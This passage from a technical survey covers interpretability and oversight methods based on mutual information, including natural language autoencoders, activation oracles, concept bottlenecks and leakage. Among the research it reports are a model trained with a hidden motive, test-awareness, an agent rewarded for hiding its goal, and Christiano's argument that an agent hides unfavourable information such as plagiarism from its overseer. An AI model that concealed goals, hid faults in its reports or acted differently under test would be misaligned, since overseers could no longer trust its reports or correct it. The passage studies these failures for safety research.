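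Because a layer has thousands of dimensions, the percentage of variance a description explains is a poor guide to how many bits of information it carries about the state. If 1,000 independent, normally distributed dimensions have equal variance, explaining 75% of the total takes at least 1,000 bits. If one dimension has 90% of the variance and the other 999 share the rest, 1.3 bits can be enough. Explained variance resembles coverage, the fraction of the state that a description accounts for, but it gives the most weight to the directions in which activations vary most, whether or not they matter to the agent.

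### Natural language autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network that turns its input into a code and rebuilds the input from that code. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used English text as the code. They worked mainly with Claude, Anthropic's language model, and built both halves of the autoencoder from copies of the model they wanted to interpret.

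The first half, the verbalizer, receives one activation vector in the place where a prompt would normally have a word, and writes a description of four or five short passages. The second half, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. It reads the description and outputs a vector. Each training step works as follows:

1. Run the original model on ordinary text, record activations at one layer and scale each to length one.
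2. Sample descriptions of each activation from the verbalizer.
3. Rebuild the activation from each description and measure the squared distance to the original.
4. Adjust the reconstructor by regression to reduce this distance. Adjust the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller distance and a penalty for drifting from its initial writing style.

The paper doesn't mention mutual information, but the reversed bound gives one way to interpret this training. Apart from constants, squared distance is the negative logarithm of a bell-curve density centred on the reconstruction. Reducing it therefore raises E[log₂ q(Z|T)], while h(Z) stays fixed because the original model doesn't change. On this reading, the training maximises a lower bound on the information the text carries about the state. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation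 Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) also traces this kind of reward back to Barber and Agakov.

The reconstruction objective doesn't require the text to be readable, and in some early runs the text degenerated into garble even as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both halves of the autoencoder on guesses from Claude Opus 4.5. They asked it to read snippets of text, imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each, and list the features most important for predicting what comes next. After this training, the autoencoders explained about 30–40% of the variance, and reinforcement learning raised this to 60–80% for three Claude models. Nobody knows h(Z) for these activations, so the percentages can't be converted into bits. But h(Z) cancels when comparing results for the same model, so the improvement reflects a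 higher bound on the mutual information.

The researchers also tested whether the descriptions became more informative to a reader, using five settings in which they knew something the activations should contain. Scores improved during training on all five, though sometimes only slightly. On one set of classification questions, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. A language model with access to the original text would probably do well on all five, so these tests are better for comparing stages of training than for showing that the descriptions reveal something hidden.

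A better argument for open-ended descriptions is that they can reveal faults nobody had thought to probe for. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one transcript, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. This led the researchers to suspect, and then find, training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. A list of concepts drawn up in advance would probably not have included "this user's first language is really Russian".

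They also tested whether the described information affects behaviour. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyming couplet, the description of its state mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, rebuilt an activation from each version and added the difference to the model's state. When they added enough of it, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", but the intervention worked only about half the time and some completions were odd.

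Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a more practical test on a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. Auditing agents that could read descriptions of the model's internal state discovered the motive in 12–15% of attempts, without access to the training data that had instilled it. Agents without the descriptions succeeded in less than 3% of attempts, even with other interpretability tools.

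The descriptions also contained many false claims. On a text about Korean history, for example, one description named a historical source that the text didn't mention. For Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's theme were right, compared with 28% about names and 24% about details. The overall rate of false claims stayed roughly the same during training. On average, deleting a true claim harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual errors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend relying on themes, and on claims that recur across neighbouring words.

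Claims about the model's beliefs are harder to check than claims about the text. The descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 suspected a test on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The rate changed as expected when the researchers made test prompts more realistic. But Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that a state which merely records how artificial a prompt looks would change in the same way. The evidence shows that something in the state distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but it doesn't establish that this is a belief about being tested.

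### Informative descriptions that are false

Suppose a verbalizer writes "the door is shut" whenever the robot's door is open, and "the door is open" whenever it is shut. A reconstructor trained alongside it learns the convention and rebuilds the door unit perfectly. The text carries a full bit about the state even though every sentence in it is false. Any one-to-one change to the meanings of the descriptions leaves I(Z;T) the same, just as inverting a unit does. Šekrst and Geld likewise say that a description can be good enough to identify a state without being a true account of it.

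A robustness study in the summer of 2026 tested how far this can happen in practice. The researchers trained autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model, and varied only the guesses used for the warm start. One autoencoder started from Claude's ordinary guesses. For another, they told Claude to identify each text's important features and then write related nonsense that was entirely false. After training, they had Claude Opus 4.8 split the descriptions of 1,000 new texts into claims and rate how true each claim was of the text, counting true claims as "plausible".

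| Guesses used for the warm start | Variance explained, before | Variance explained, after | Plausible claims, before | Plausible claims, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 61% | 70% | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 33% | 68% | 0.08% | 0.7% |

"Before" and "after" refer to reinforcement learning. The two autoencoders ended up almost equally good at reconstruction, although one produced about eleven times as many plausible claims as the other. Reinforcement learning made the ordinary descriptions considerably less plausible and the false ones only slightly more plausible.

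Training removed text that served no purpose. In a further experiment, every initial guess ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, and this sentence disappeared within the first 12% of reinforcement learning. When the guesses instead expressed a love of Carthage throughout, mentions of the city fell to 0.6% of descriptions within 200 steps. A constant sentence takes up limited space without carrying information about the state. A false claim can still be worth keeping if it varies with the state, because it then carries some information.

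It isn't clear how much of the information was in the false claims. Even when told to write nonsense, Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and an autoencoder trained only on the final passage, which describes that word, explained 67% of the variance. A few true words may therefore have carried most of the information. Or the false claims may have formed a code that the reconstructor learned to decode. The study used one small model, so its figures may not apply to larger ones, but it shows that good reconstruction is possible when nearly all the claims are false.

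Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by rewording descriptions, reordering their passages and translating them into French. None of these changes harmed reconstruction much, which is evidence against a code that depends on particular words or their order. But these tests would not detect a code made of false meanings. If a verbalizer writes "Mozart" whenever the text is about Beethoven, the French translation still mentions Mozart, and the reconstructor can still rebuild the right state.

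Lek and colleagues measured the usefulness and truth of descriptions separately in four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. In the one for Qwen2.5-7B, 92.6% of claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text. Even so, another language model that saw only the description picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates 98.0% of the time. If the candidates were equally likely to be correct, Fano's inequality implies that the descriptions carried at least 3.1 of the 3.3 bits needed to choose. When the researchers trained new autoencoders for three open models, false claims and writing faults increased as reconstruction improved. This differs from the flat rate in the Claude models, and the reason isn't known.

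Squared error also misses some kinds of information entirely. Suppose a state points up, down, left or right with equal probability, and the verbalizer describes it as "horizontal". This description removes one of the two bits of uncertainty about the state. But left and right average to zero, as do all four directions, so the guess that minimizes squared error is the same with or without the description. The verbalizer therefore gets no credit for a true and informative statement.

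Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor both the text and a noisy copy of the activation, and trains it to remove the noise. "Horizontal" now helps, because it rules out up and down. On three models, this method kept much of the gain in usefulness while limiting the growth in false claims. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that it still doesn't directly reward truth. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) also developed extensions that reduce false claims, and others that draw on activations from several layers and positions. They found that long training can lower scores on some auditing tests, so training longer for reconstruction doesn't always help an overseer.

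### Asking questions and choosing words

A different method lets the overseer ask about the state directly. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. In one example, the other model had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it, and the oracle named the word when asked.

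According to Anthropic, the oracles were trained to answer questions about how a model's instructions would make it behave, answer yes/no questions about a text, and predict the words before or after an activation. They matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four auditing tasks, although they had never trained on activations from the altered models they examined.

An oracle works like a probe whose concept can be changed by asking a different question. If it assigns probabilities to its answers and the true labels are known, its cross-entropy gives the same kind of lower bound on I(F;Z) as a probe's. It also shares a probe's main limitation, since it only gives information about the concepts someone asks about. An oracle asked whether the model represents a user as Russian might also take a hint from the question, whereas a verbalizer receives no such cue. When Fraser-Taliente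 and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings of a question changed the scores by about 10%.

Anthropic also warns that an oracle may infer something that the original model has not. A model's state may contain several clues that a user is Irish, even if the model hasn't drawn that conclusion, and an oracle could infer it from the clues. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which an oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from the activation and answers from that text. The information is in the state either way, so mutual information can't distinguish an answer the model had reached from one the oracle computed.

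Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) chose words to describe one part of a state at a time in *Interpreting and Steering LLMs with Mutual Information-based Explanations on Sparse Autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The directions often correspond to recognisable concepts but have no names. Researchers usually name each one by collecting the passages that activate it most strongly, but this tends to produce repeated phrases instead of a topic.

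Wu and colleagues took 65,536 directions from a sparse autoencoder for the language model Mistral-7B. For each direction c, they picked the ten words w from a fixed vocabulary with the highest values of

p(w|c) log p(c|w)

They calculated both probabilities from how closely the direction matches the model's output vector for each word. The second factor penalises words that match many directions. One resulting list included "phone", "location" and "smoke", which another language model summarised as emergency response and location tracking.

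The formula is derived from mutual information using strong simplifications. Wu and colleagues assume that each piece of knowledge almost certainly corresponds to one direction. Taken literally, this leaves almost no uncertainty for a word to reduce, so the mutual information would be close to zero. The score also adds up words separately, so two synonyms count twice even if the second adds no information. The probabilities come from comparing vectors, not from counting how often words and directions occur together. The formula can therefore be used to rank words, but its values shouldn't be read as bits.

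A language model judged that the words explained 67% of the directions, compared with 23% and 15% for two methods based on passages. Much of the gap came from directions that never became active in the test texts, so the other two methods had no passages to use. Among active directions, the figures were 67%, 59% and 39%. The judge also compared the words with a summary of those same words, so the test mostly measured whether the words fit together.

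An intervention gives more independent evidence. Wu and colleagues used the descriptions to select safety-related directions, then strengthened those directions while the model ran. Attempts to trick the model into harmful answers succeeded 73.2% of the time, down from 81.6%. With directions selected by the other two methods, the success rates were 80.6% and 83.0%. The chosen words therefore had some connection to what the directions do, though the effect on safety was small.

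### Chess concepts that people lack

Some of what a state contains may have no name in any language. The human concepts that *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* looked for mostly described AlphaZero's earlier layers. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) searched the later layers for concepts that human players don't have.

For a given position, they took the continuation that AlphaZero's search preferred and several that it rejected. They then looked for a direction v in the network's activations, with as few nonzero entries as possible, such that

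v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations along the preferred and rejected continuations. Such a direction is a candidate for the idea behind the plan. No person has to label anything.

Two filters then removed most of the candidates. The first kept a concept only if an earlier version of AlphaZero, which usually chose different moves in positions illustrating it, could learn it from examples. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. The second kept a concept only if its direction could be rebuilt better from activations in AlphaZero's games than from activations in human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest.

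The researchers had reason to expect that AlphaZero's games would contain something human games lack. At one late layer, activations from 17,184 positions in AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 dimensions, while activations from the same number of positions in human games spanned 7,857. The raw positions spanned almost the same number of dimensions in both sets, 728 for AlphaZero's games and 730 for human games. If an overseer tests only positions from human play, a concept may therefore be missing from the test data as well as from the list of human concepts.

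Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the teaching experiment. They first solved puzzles that illustrated three or four of the concepts, with four puzzles for each. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, without any names or explanations for the concepts, and finally tried new ones. The published version of the study, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, gives these scores:

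| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be rises about 5% of the time. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. They note that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty, and that studying AlphaZero's solutions may have encouraged the grandmasters to look for unusual moves in general. No grandmaster studied unrelated AlphaZero games for comparison, so the experiment can't separate a general habit of looking for unusual moves from learning the specific concepts.

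In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. In AlphaZero's line, the bishop first goes two squares further along the same diagonal, which draws an enemy pawn forward, and then retreats to the square the grandmaster chose. With the pawn out of place, White can later give up the queen for long-term advantage. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both familiar ideas, but the combination surprised the grandmaster. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly and acknowledge that their description may be incomplete. They suggest that a truly new concept may need a new word.

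A chess program could therefore get a perfect score on every concept in a textbook while choosing its moves for reasons that aren't in the textbook. Adding the new concepts to the list doesn't solve the problem, because each is defined by a direction in the program's state. If F is "v · z is above a certain threshold", the state determines F exactly, so I(F;Z) equals H(F) and the concept counts as 100% readable even if no person has learned it. The evidence of learning came instead from the grandmasters' results on new puzzles.

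## Training agents to carry readable information

Schut and colleagues tried to teach an agent's concepts to people. The opposite approach is to train the agent so that its internal state carries concepts people already have. The Barber–Agakov bound can serve as the training objective because it is differentiable, so ordinary network training can calculate how a small change to any of the agent's parameters would change the bound.

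### The objective

Write θ for the agent's parameters and φ for the probe's. Training minimises

task loss(θ) − λ · ( H(F) + E[log₂ q_φ(F|Z_θ)] )

where the task loss measures how badly the agent does its job, and λ is the amount of task loss that one bit of readable information is worth. The agent and the probe learn at the same time, but the objective affects each part differently:

- The probe learns to predict the feature from the state.
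- The layers that produce the state learn to make the feature easy for the probe to predict, while still giving later layers what they need for the task.
- The layers after the state learn only to do the task, because the bound doesn't depend on them.

Suppose we train the robot that encrypts its units, using a linear probe for the door's position. The robot earns the bonus only if it stores that position in a form the probe can read. The mutual information is one bit before and after training, so training raises the usable information but not the mutual information. However, the robot could earn the full bonus by adding a separate unit for the door's position that nothing else uses, like the earlier unit for the wall's colour.

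The bonus can also distort the agent's behavior if the agent can influence the feature. If a door is open 1% of the time, its entropy is only 0.08 bits, so a robot that can open the door would earn a larger bonus by leaving it open half the time. Dropping H(F) from the objective instead rewards the robot for keeping the door permanently shut, which makes the door's state perfectly predictable. Neither problem occurs when the training situations are fixed in advance or when the trainer sets the feature at random.

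### InfoGAN

*InfoGAN* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2016) applied the objective to a generative adversarial network, in which a generator turns random numbers into images and a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. The generator can normally use its random input in any way, however tangled. InfoGAN sets aside part of the input as a "code" and adds a probe trained to recover the code from the finished image. The generator then minimises its usual loss minus λ times the bound. The trainer draws the code from a fixed distribution, so its entropy can't change.

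On images of handwritten digits, the researchers used a code with ten equally likely values. The bound quickly reached its maximum of log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits. The researchers then matched each code value to a digit. With this matching, the code that the probe assigned to an image gave the wrong digit 5% of the time. If the digits are equally common, Fano's inequality implies that the assigned code carries at least 2.9 bits about the digit. Two continuous codes controlled the digits' slant and width. On photographs of celebrities, other codes changed glasses, hairstyle, emotion and the direction of the face.

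No one labelled these properties for the network, and the objective doesn't refer to them. The 3.32 bits are information about the code, so any division of images into ten equally common, recognisable groups would score the same. The generator could use the code for ten combinations of slant and thickness, as long as the results looked realistic to the discriminator. Even if the groups are digits, there are over 3.6 million ways to assign the ten code values to them, all with the same mutual information, so people have to look at the images and decide what each value means.

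The match with human concepts came from the researchers' choices, not from the bound. They chose ten groups, which suits a collection of ten digits. For computer-generated faces and chairs, they used different training settings for different properties and showed whichever of five runs most resembled earlier results from supervised networks. InfoGAN therefore shows that a code can match a human concept, but not how often it would do so without this help.

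### Codes for styles of driving

*InfoGAIL* (Li, Song and Ermon, 2017) extended the method to agents that learn by imitation. Experts may do the same task in different ways, and an agent that imitates all of them at once can learn a poor mixture of their methods. InfoGAIL gives the agent a random code at the start of each run. A discriminator compares the agent's actions with the experts', and a probe is trained to recover the code from what the agent sees and does. The agent gets a higher reward when its actions resemble an expert's and reveal the code.

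The main tests used a driving simulator and gave the agent camera images of the road. In one, 80 unlabeled demonstrations of 100 frames each showed a car passing another on the left or the right, and the code had two values. After training, one value produced passes on the left and the other passes on the right. The probe identified the side correctly in 81.9% of single frames from the human demonstrations. Chance was 50%, a standard clustering method scored 55.4%, and a convolutional network scored 90.8%. If the sides were equally common, 81.9% implies at least 0.32 bits per frame. In a similar test with turns from the inside or outside lane, the probe was right on almost every frame.

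Without the information bonus, the agent didn't separate the two styles. It passed on the right and then swung suddenly to the left, which matched many individual frames but neither kind of demonstration as a whole. The bonus thus improved the imitation and made it easier to describe. However, the researchers had selected demonstrations with two obvious styles and provided a code with two values, so the code had few other differences to represent. The paper also reports an agent that drove slightly further without a crash than the human driver, but this agent had no code, so the result isn't evidence for the information bonus.

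### Revealing or hiding a goal

In *InfoGAIL*, the code is an arbitrary number until somebody interprets it. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, used a variable that already had a meaning, the agent's goal. Their agent, Alice, knows which of two places holds a reward. Another agent, Bob, has to work it out by watching her. Alice trains alone to maximise

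reward + β · I(A;G|S)

where A is her action, G her goal and S her position. A positive β rewards her for revealing the goal, and a negative β rewards her for hiding it. With so few goals and actions, the researchers could compare her actions under each goal directly and didn't need a probe.

The two possible goals were the top corners of a 5×5 grid. Alice's step carries one bit about the goal if she always steps sideways towards it, half a bit if she tosses a coin between stepping sideways towards it and stepping up, and none if she always steps up. With β = 0.025 she learned to signal the goal with her first step, and with β = −0.025 she went up as far as she could before turning. Both routes were equally short, so she lost no reward by taking either. Bob took about 30% longer to reach the goal when Alice was hiding it than when she was revealing it.

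In a second game, Alice needed a key to enter one of two doors. Taking a key that opened only one door revealed her goal, but the master key, which opened both, was further away. With β = −0.25, she learned to fetch the master key about half the time, giving up some reward to hide her goal. Bob then reached the door first or at the same time in far fewer than half of the games, compared with nearly all of them when Alice had no incentive to hide her goal.

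The environments are tiny, and the results are for the best of ten Bobs trained with each Alice. They still show that the same method can make an agent more or less readable, depending on the sign of one term in the objective. Strouse and colleagues also note that an observer with limited abilities may be unable to decode all the information Alice provides.

### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model addresses two of the weaknesses above by using labelled concepts and forcing the decision to depend on them. One part of the network predicts the concepts from the input, and another part calculates the answer from those predictions alone. In a model that identifies birds, the concepts might include wing colour and beak shape. An overseer can read the predictions, correct a wrong one and see how the answer changes.

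*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to train a model whose first part predicts concepts and whose second part uses them to do the task. In independent training, the two parts learn separately, the second from the true concept labels. In sequential training, the second part learns from the first part's predictions. In joint training, both parts learn together by minimising the task loss plus λ times the concept loss. For yes/no concepts, the concept loss is the cross-entropy of a probe, so joint training is the general objective with the added constraint that later layers take input only from the concept units.

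The rule has a loophole, because a unit that predicts a concept can carry other information too. *Leakage* is the information in the concept units about the task's answer, Y, beyond what the true concepts provide:

I(Z;Y|F) = H(Y|F) − H(Y|F,Z)

*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) uses this definition, where Z is the set of concept units and F is the set of true concepts. Leakage is zero if the true concepts determine the answer. Otherwise, training for correct answers favors networks that encode the missing information somewhere.

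### A confidence value that contains the answer

Suppose a robot must decide whether to enter a room, and "the door is open" is its only concept. The correct answer also depends on whether a person is standing in the doorway, which is not on the list. The concept unit outputs the probability that the door is open:

| Situation | Frequency | Correct answer | Unit's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door shut | 50% | Stay | 0.01 |
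| Door open, doorway clear | 25% | Enter | 0.99 |
| Door open, person in doorway | 25% | Stay | 0.90 |

An overseer who treats any output above 0.5 as "open" would find the unit right every time. But the second part of the network can also be right every time by entering only when the output is above 0.95. Knowing only whether the door is open leaves an average of 0.5 bits of uncertainty about the answer, while knowing the unit's exact output leaves none, so the leakage is 0.5 bits.

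Training favours this arrangement. Lowering the output from 0.99 to 0.90 when someone is in the doorway raises the concept loss by 0.034 bits on average, but it can reduce the task loss by 0.5 bits. The concept loss would need about 15 times the weight of the task loss to cancel this gain, and over 130 times the weight if the network lowered the output only to 0.98.

The leak also makes corrections dangerous. If an overseer saw an output of 0.90, checked that the door was open and raised the value to 0.99, the correction would send the robot into the person. Parisini and colleagues give a medical example. A model that recommends cancer treatment from local biopsies might have concepts such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, so the model may store signs of this in its concept values. A doctor who corrects a value could then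 change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the concept.

Rounding the unit's output to 0 or 1 stops this leak. The robot would then choose correctly at most 75% of the time, because it couldn't tell a clear doorway from a blocked one.

### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues score each concept unit by comparing it with the true concept:

leakage score = max(0, I(Zᵢ;Y) − I(Fᵢ;Y)) / H(Y)

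For the robot, the unit carries 0.81 bits about the answer, and the door carries 0.31. The difference, divided by the answer's entropy of 0.81 bits, gives a score of 0.62. A second score measures how much more information two units carry about each other than the true concepts do.

They tested the scores against the effect of corrections. Their intervention score is the accuracy the second part of the model could reach if trained on the true concepts, minus its accuracy when an overseer replaces every predicted concept with its true value. On one set of computer-generated images, two models had perfect concept accuracy and perfect task accuracy, but their intervention scores were 0.000 and 0.674. Correcting all the concepts in the second model therefore left its accuracy 67 percentage points below what those concepts allow. The only difference in training was that the concept loss had a tenth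 of the weight in the second model.

Across eight test settings, the leakage score's correlation with the intervention score ranged from 0.49 on images of skin lesions to 0.84 on simple shapes. In every setting, this correlation was stronger than an earlier measure's. The new scores were also close to zero for models that round their concepts, as they should be. Giving the concept loss more weight reduced leakage but did not eliminate it. Very high weights made the model learn its task poorly or increased leakage again.

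The score can miss some leakage. By the rules of mutual information,

I(Z;Y) − I(F;Y) = I(Z;Y|F) − I(F;Y|Z)

so it understates leakage if the unit has lost relevant information about its own concept. Since it checks one unit at a time, it can also miss an answer spread over two units, as with the staircase light's two switches.

A low leakage score is also uninformative if the model doesn't rely on its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports average scores of 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck and 0.002 for an energy-based variant, but the variant predicts the answer directly from the image. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) counts bypassing the concepts in this way as a separate source of leakage. The score is still used, and *CBM-Bench* (2026) adopted it in November to compare models.

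One simple test doesn't require estimating mutual information. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shuffles the concept labels among the training images, retrains the model and measures its accuracy. The shuffled labels provide no information about the images, so a model that depends on the concepts' meaning should do no better than chance. One existing design failed this test badly because its second part got the answer from the exact values of the concept units. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect such failures. If a linear rule can separate the classes in the original image representation, one can probably still separate them after the representation has passed through enough randomly chosen "concepts". When a model uses many concepts, high accuracy is therefore poor evidence that they match their labels.

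### Penalising everything except the concept

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that leakage follows from the objective itself. Training rewards each unit for carrying information about its concept and never penalises it for carrying anything else. They add a penalty on

I(Zⱼ; X | Fⱼ)

which is the information that unit j has about the input, X, beyond its own concept. To reduce this quantity, they give each concept value a fixed target, such as +3 for "yes" and −3 for "no", add random noise to the unit and penalise its squared distance from the target. Pictures with the same concept value then produce nearly the same output, and the noise hides small differences that remain. In the robot, the penalty would pull the outputs for clear and blocked doorways together.

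To test the method, they left some relevant properties off the concept list and trained classifiers to recover them from the concept units. The table gives the share of uncertainty about these properties that the units remove, beyond what the listed concepts already explain:

| Images | Hidden information, no penalty | Hidden information, strongest penalty | Task accuracy, no penalty | Task accuracy, strongest penalty |
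|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (MPI3D) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Coloured shapes (Shapes3D) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds (CUB) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animals (AwA2) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

On the first set of images, the ordinary bottleneck's near-perfect accuracy depended almost entirely on information outside its concepts. Two other designs that limit what can pass through the concepts scored about 24% on those images, close to the result with the strongest penalty. Almudévar and colleagues argue that the lower accuracy is not a fault, because it shows how accurate predictions can be when they rely on the concepts alone. The penalty barely affected how well the units predicted their own concepts. For birds, that accuracy fell from 96.3% to 95.8%.

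The results for photographs are less encouraging. The strongest penalty removed only a twentieth of the hidden information, and the researchers acknowledge that removing all of it is difficult when images vary a lot. Their measure also covers only the properties left off the concept list, not the answer itself. With the weakest penalty on the coloured shapes, the measure fell to 2.5%, yet the model still got every answer right. The listed concepts support an accuracy of only about 30%, so the units must still have contained the answer in a form the measure missed.

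If the concept list is incomplete, an overseer can either let the agent use information that the list doesn't cover or restrict it to the listed concepts and accept worse performance. Extending the list is better, but it requires someone to know what is missing.

### Unlabelled concepts in a team of agents

*Escaping Local Views* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) combines a bottleneck with unlabelled concepts. Each agent controls one unit in battles from the video game StarCraft II and sees only what is nearby. It has 16 concept slots and judges possible actions from their contents, weighted according to the situation. One decoder is trained to reconstruct the agent's observation from its slots, and another to reconstruct the whole battle from all the agents' slots. As with natural language autoencoders, reducing the reconstruction error raises a lower bound on mutual information, here between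 the slots and the observation.

This objective rewards information about everything the agent observes, whether or not it corresponds to a human concept. After training, the researchers named the slots by measuring how strongly each one affected the reconstruction of 11 parts of the observation, such as a particular enemy or the agent's own state. They then assigned each part to a different slot. This procedure always produces 11 named slots, even if some fit their names poorly.

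They also forced individual slots to "absent" or "present" in a scenario with three agents against five enemies. The unaltered team won every battle. The results for five of the slots were:

| Name assigned to the slot | Win rate, forced absent | Win rate, forced present |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy 3 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Agent's own state | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Enemy 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Previous action | 0.60 | 0.90 |
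| Teammate 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Each win rate comes from only ten battles, so a rate of 0.90 could easily be chance. A fall from ten wins to none could not, so the agents clearly use some of these slots. The test doesn't establish that the slots are named correctly, because agents could lose a battle for reasons other than losing track of enemy 3. Agents that ignored enemy 3 but otherwise fought normally would be stronger evidence. Sun and colleagues provide some evidence of this kind for the slot named after enemy 1, whose activity over one battle fell as that enemy moved away, rose when it returned and dropped sharply when it died.

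Each slot contains 16 numbers, so it can hold a lot of information that its name doesn't cover. The slots follow the design of concept embedding models, which represent each concept with several numbers instead of one. In the object images that Almudévar and colleagues used, such a model removed 43.2% of the uncertainty about the property left off the list of concepts, compared with 35.0% for an ordinary network with no concepts.

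### Christiano's objection

An agent that chooses its own actions can also respond to an information bonus by changing what it does. In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered rewarding an agent for giving its overseer informative reports. He argued that if the reward for informativeness is small, the agent does better by omitting unfavourable information, and if it is large, the agent favours actions that give it more to report, even when those actions are worse.

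The novel-writing program that Taylor and colleagues imagined can illustrate both problems. Suppose a judge gives an original novel 8 points, a plagiarised novel 10 points if the plagiarism goes unnoticed, and 0 if the program reports it. Identifying the copied books gives the judge two bits of information, and an original novel has nothing comparable to report. The program's total rewards are then:

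| What the program does | Total reward | λ = 1 | λ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plagiarises and doesn't report it | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Plagiarises and reports it | 2λ | 2 | 12 |
| Writes an original novel | 8 | 8 | 8 |

With a weight of 1, the program hides its plagiarism, though it could still collect a bonus for revealing harmless facts, such as where it got the idea for the setting. With a weight of 6, it plagiarises so that it can earn the bonus for revealing it. No weight makes writing an original novel the best choice, because any bonus large enough to make revealing plagiarism better than hiding it also makes plagiarising and revealing it better than honest work.

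The example depends on the original novel offering less to report. If both novels offered two bits, the original would score 8 + 2λ and be the best choice for any weight above 1. The objection is therefore strongest when the agent can control how much there is to report. Alice's detour to the master key shows that a trained agent will accept a worse route to change how much its actions reveal, although she did so to reveal less.

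A natural response is to separate the two objectives. One part of the system chooses actions and learns only from the task reward, while another part reports on those actions and learns only from how informative its reports are. Reporting plagiarism then doesn't reduce the reporting part's reward, and the acting part gets no extra reward for creating more to report. This removes both direct incentives in Christiano's argument.

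Using a separate reporter doesn't make the reports understandable, because a reporter rewarded only for information can use a code. It also doesn't supply the missing labels. Training a reporter to recognise plagiarism requires examples in which the correct answer is known, and the original problem was that the judge couldn't detect plagiarism. The bound was added to the training objective to make the acting part's state easier to read, and a separate reporter doesn't do that either.

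An indirect incentive may also remain. If the judge uses the reports when awarding points, the acting part benefits from any form of plagiarism that the reporter misses. Having the judge ignore the reports during training removes that incentive, but it also removes the penalty for plagiarism that the reporter could have caught.

A score becomes weaker evidence once an agent has been trained to improve it. An overseer who has trained a robot to score well on a door probe would learn more from a test that was not used in training, such as changing the robot's door unit and checking whether the robot tries to drive through a shut door.

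## Whether high mutual information amounts to understanding

"Understanding" here can mean the agent's understanding of a feature or a person's understanding of the agent. A mutual information score alone is not enough to determine whether either is present, and one can exist without the other. An engineer can understand a thermostat completely, although few people would say the thermostat understands temperature. AlphaZero plays chess better than any person, and people understand only part of how it does so.

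### A casing, a rock and a computer that maps itself

In *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* and the posts that followed it, Flint (2021) tried to define what it means for knowledge to accumulate inside a physical system. He wanted a way to check whether an AI system understands something, such as human psychology, without relying on its answers, since a deceptive system could give false ones. He also wanted to start from physical facts alone, so that an observer could ask whether knowledge is accumulating in a region of matter without first assuming that it contains a computer or a mind.

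Mutual information seems at first to be a suitable measure of understanding. Suppose a shipping container holds an object and a computer that uses a camera to find the object and record its location. Over many trials with the object in different places, the mutual information between the computer and the rest of the container rises once the computer has stored the location, whatever format it uses.

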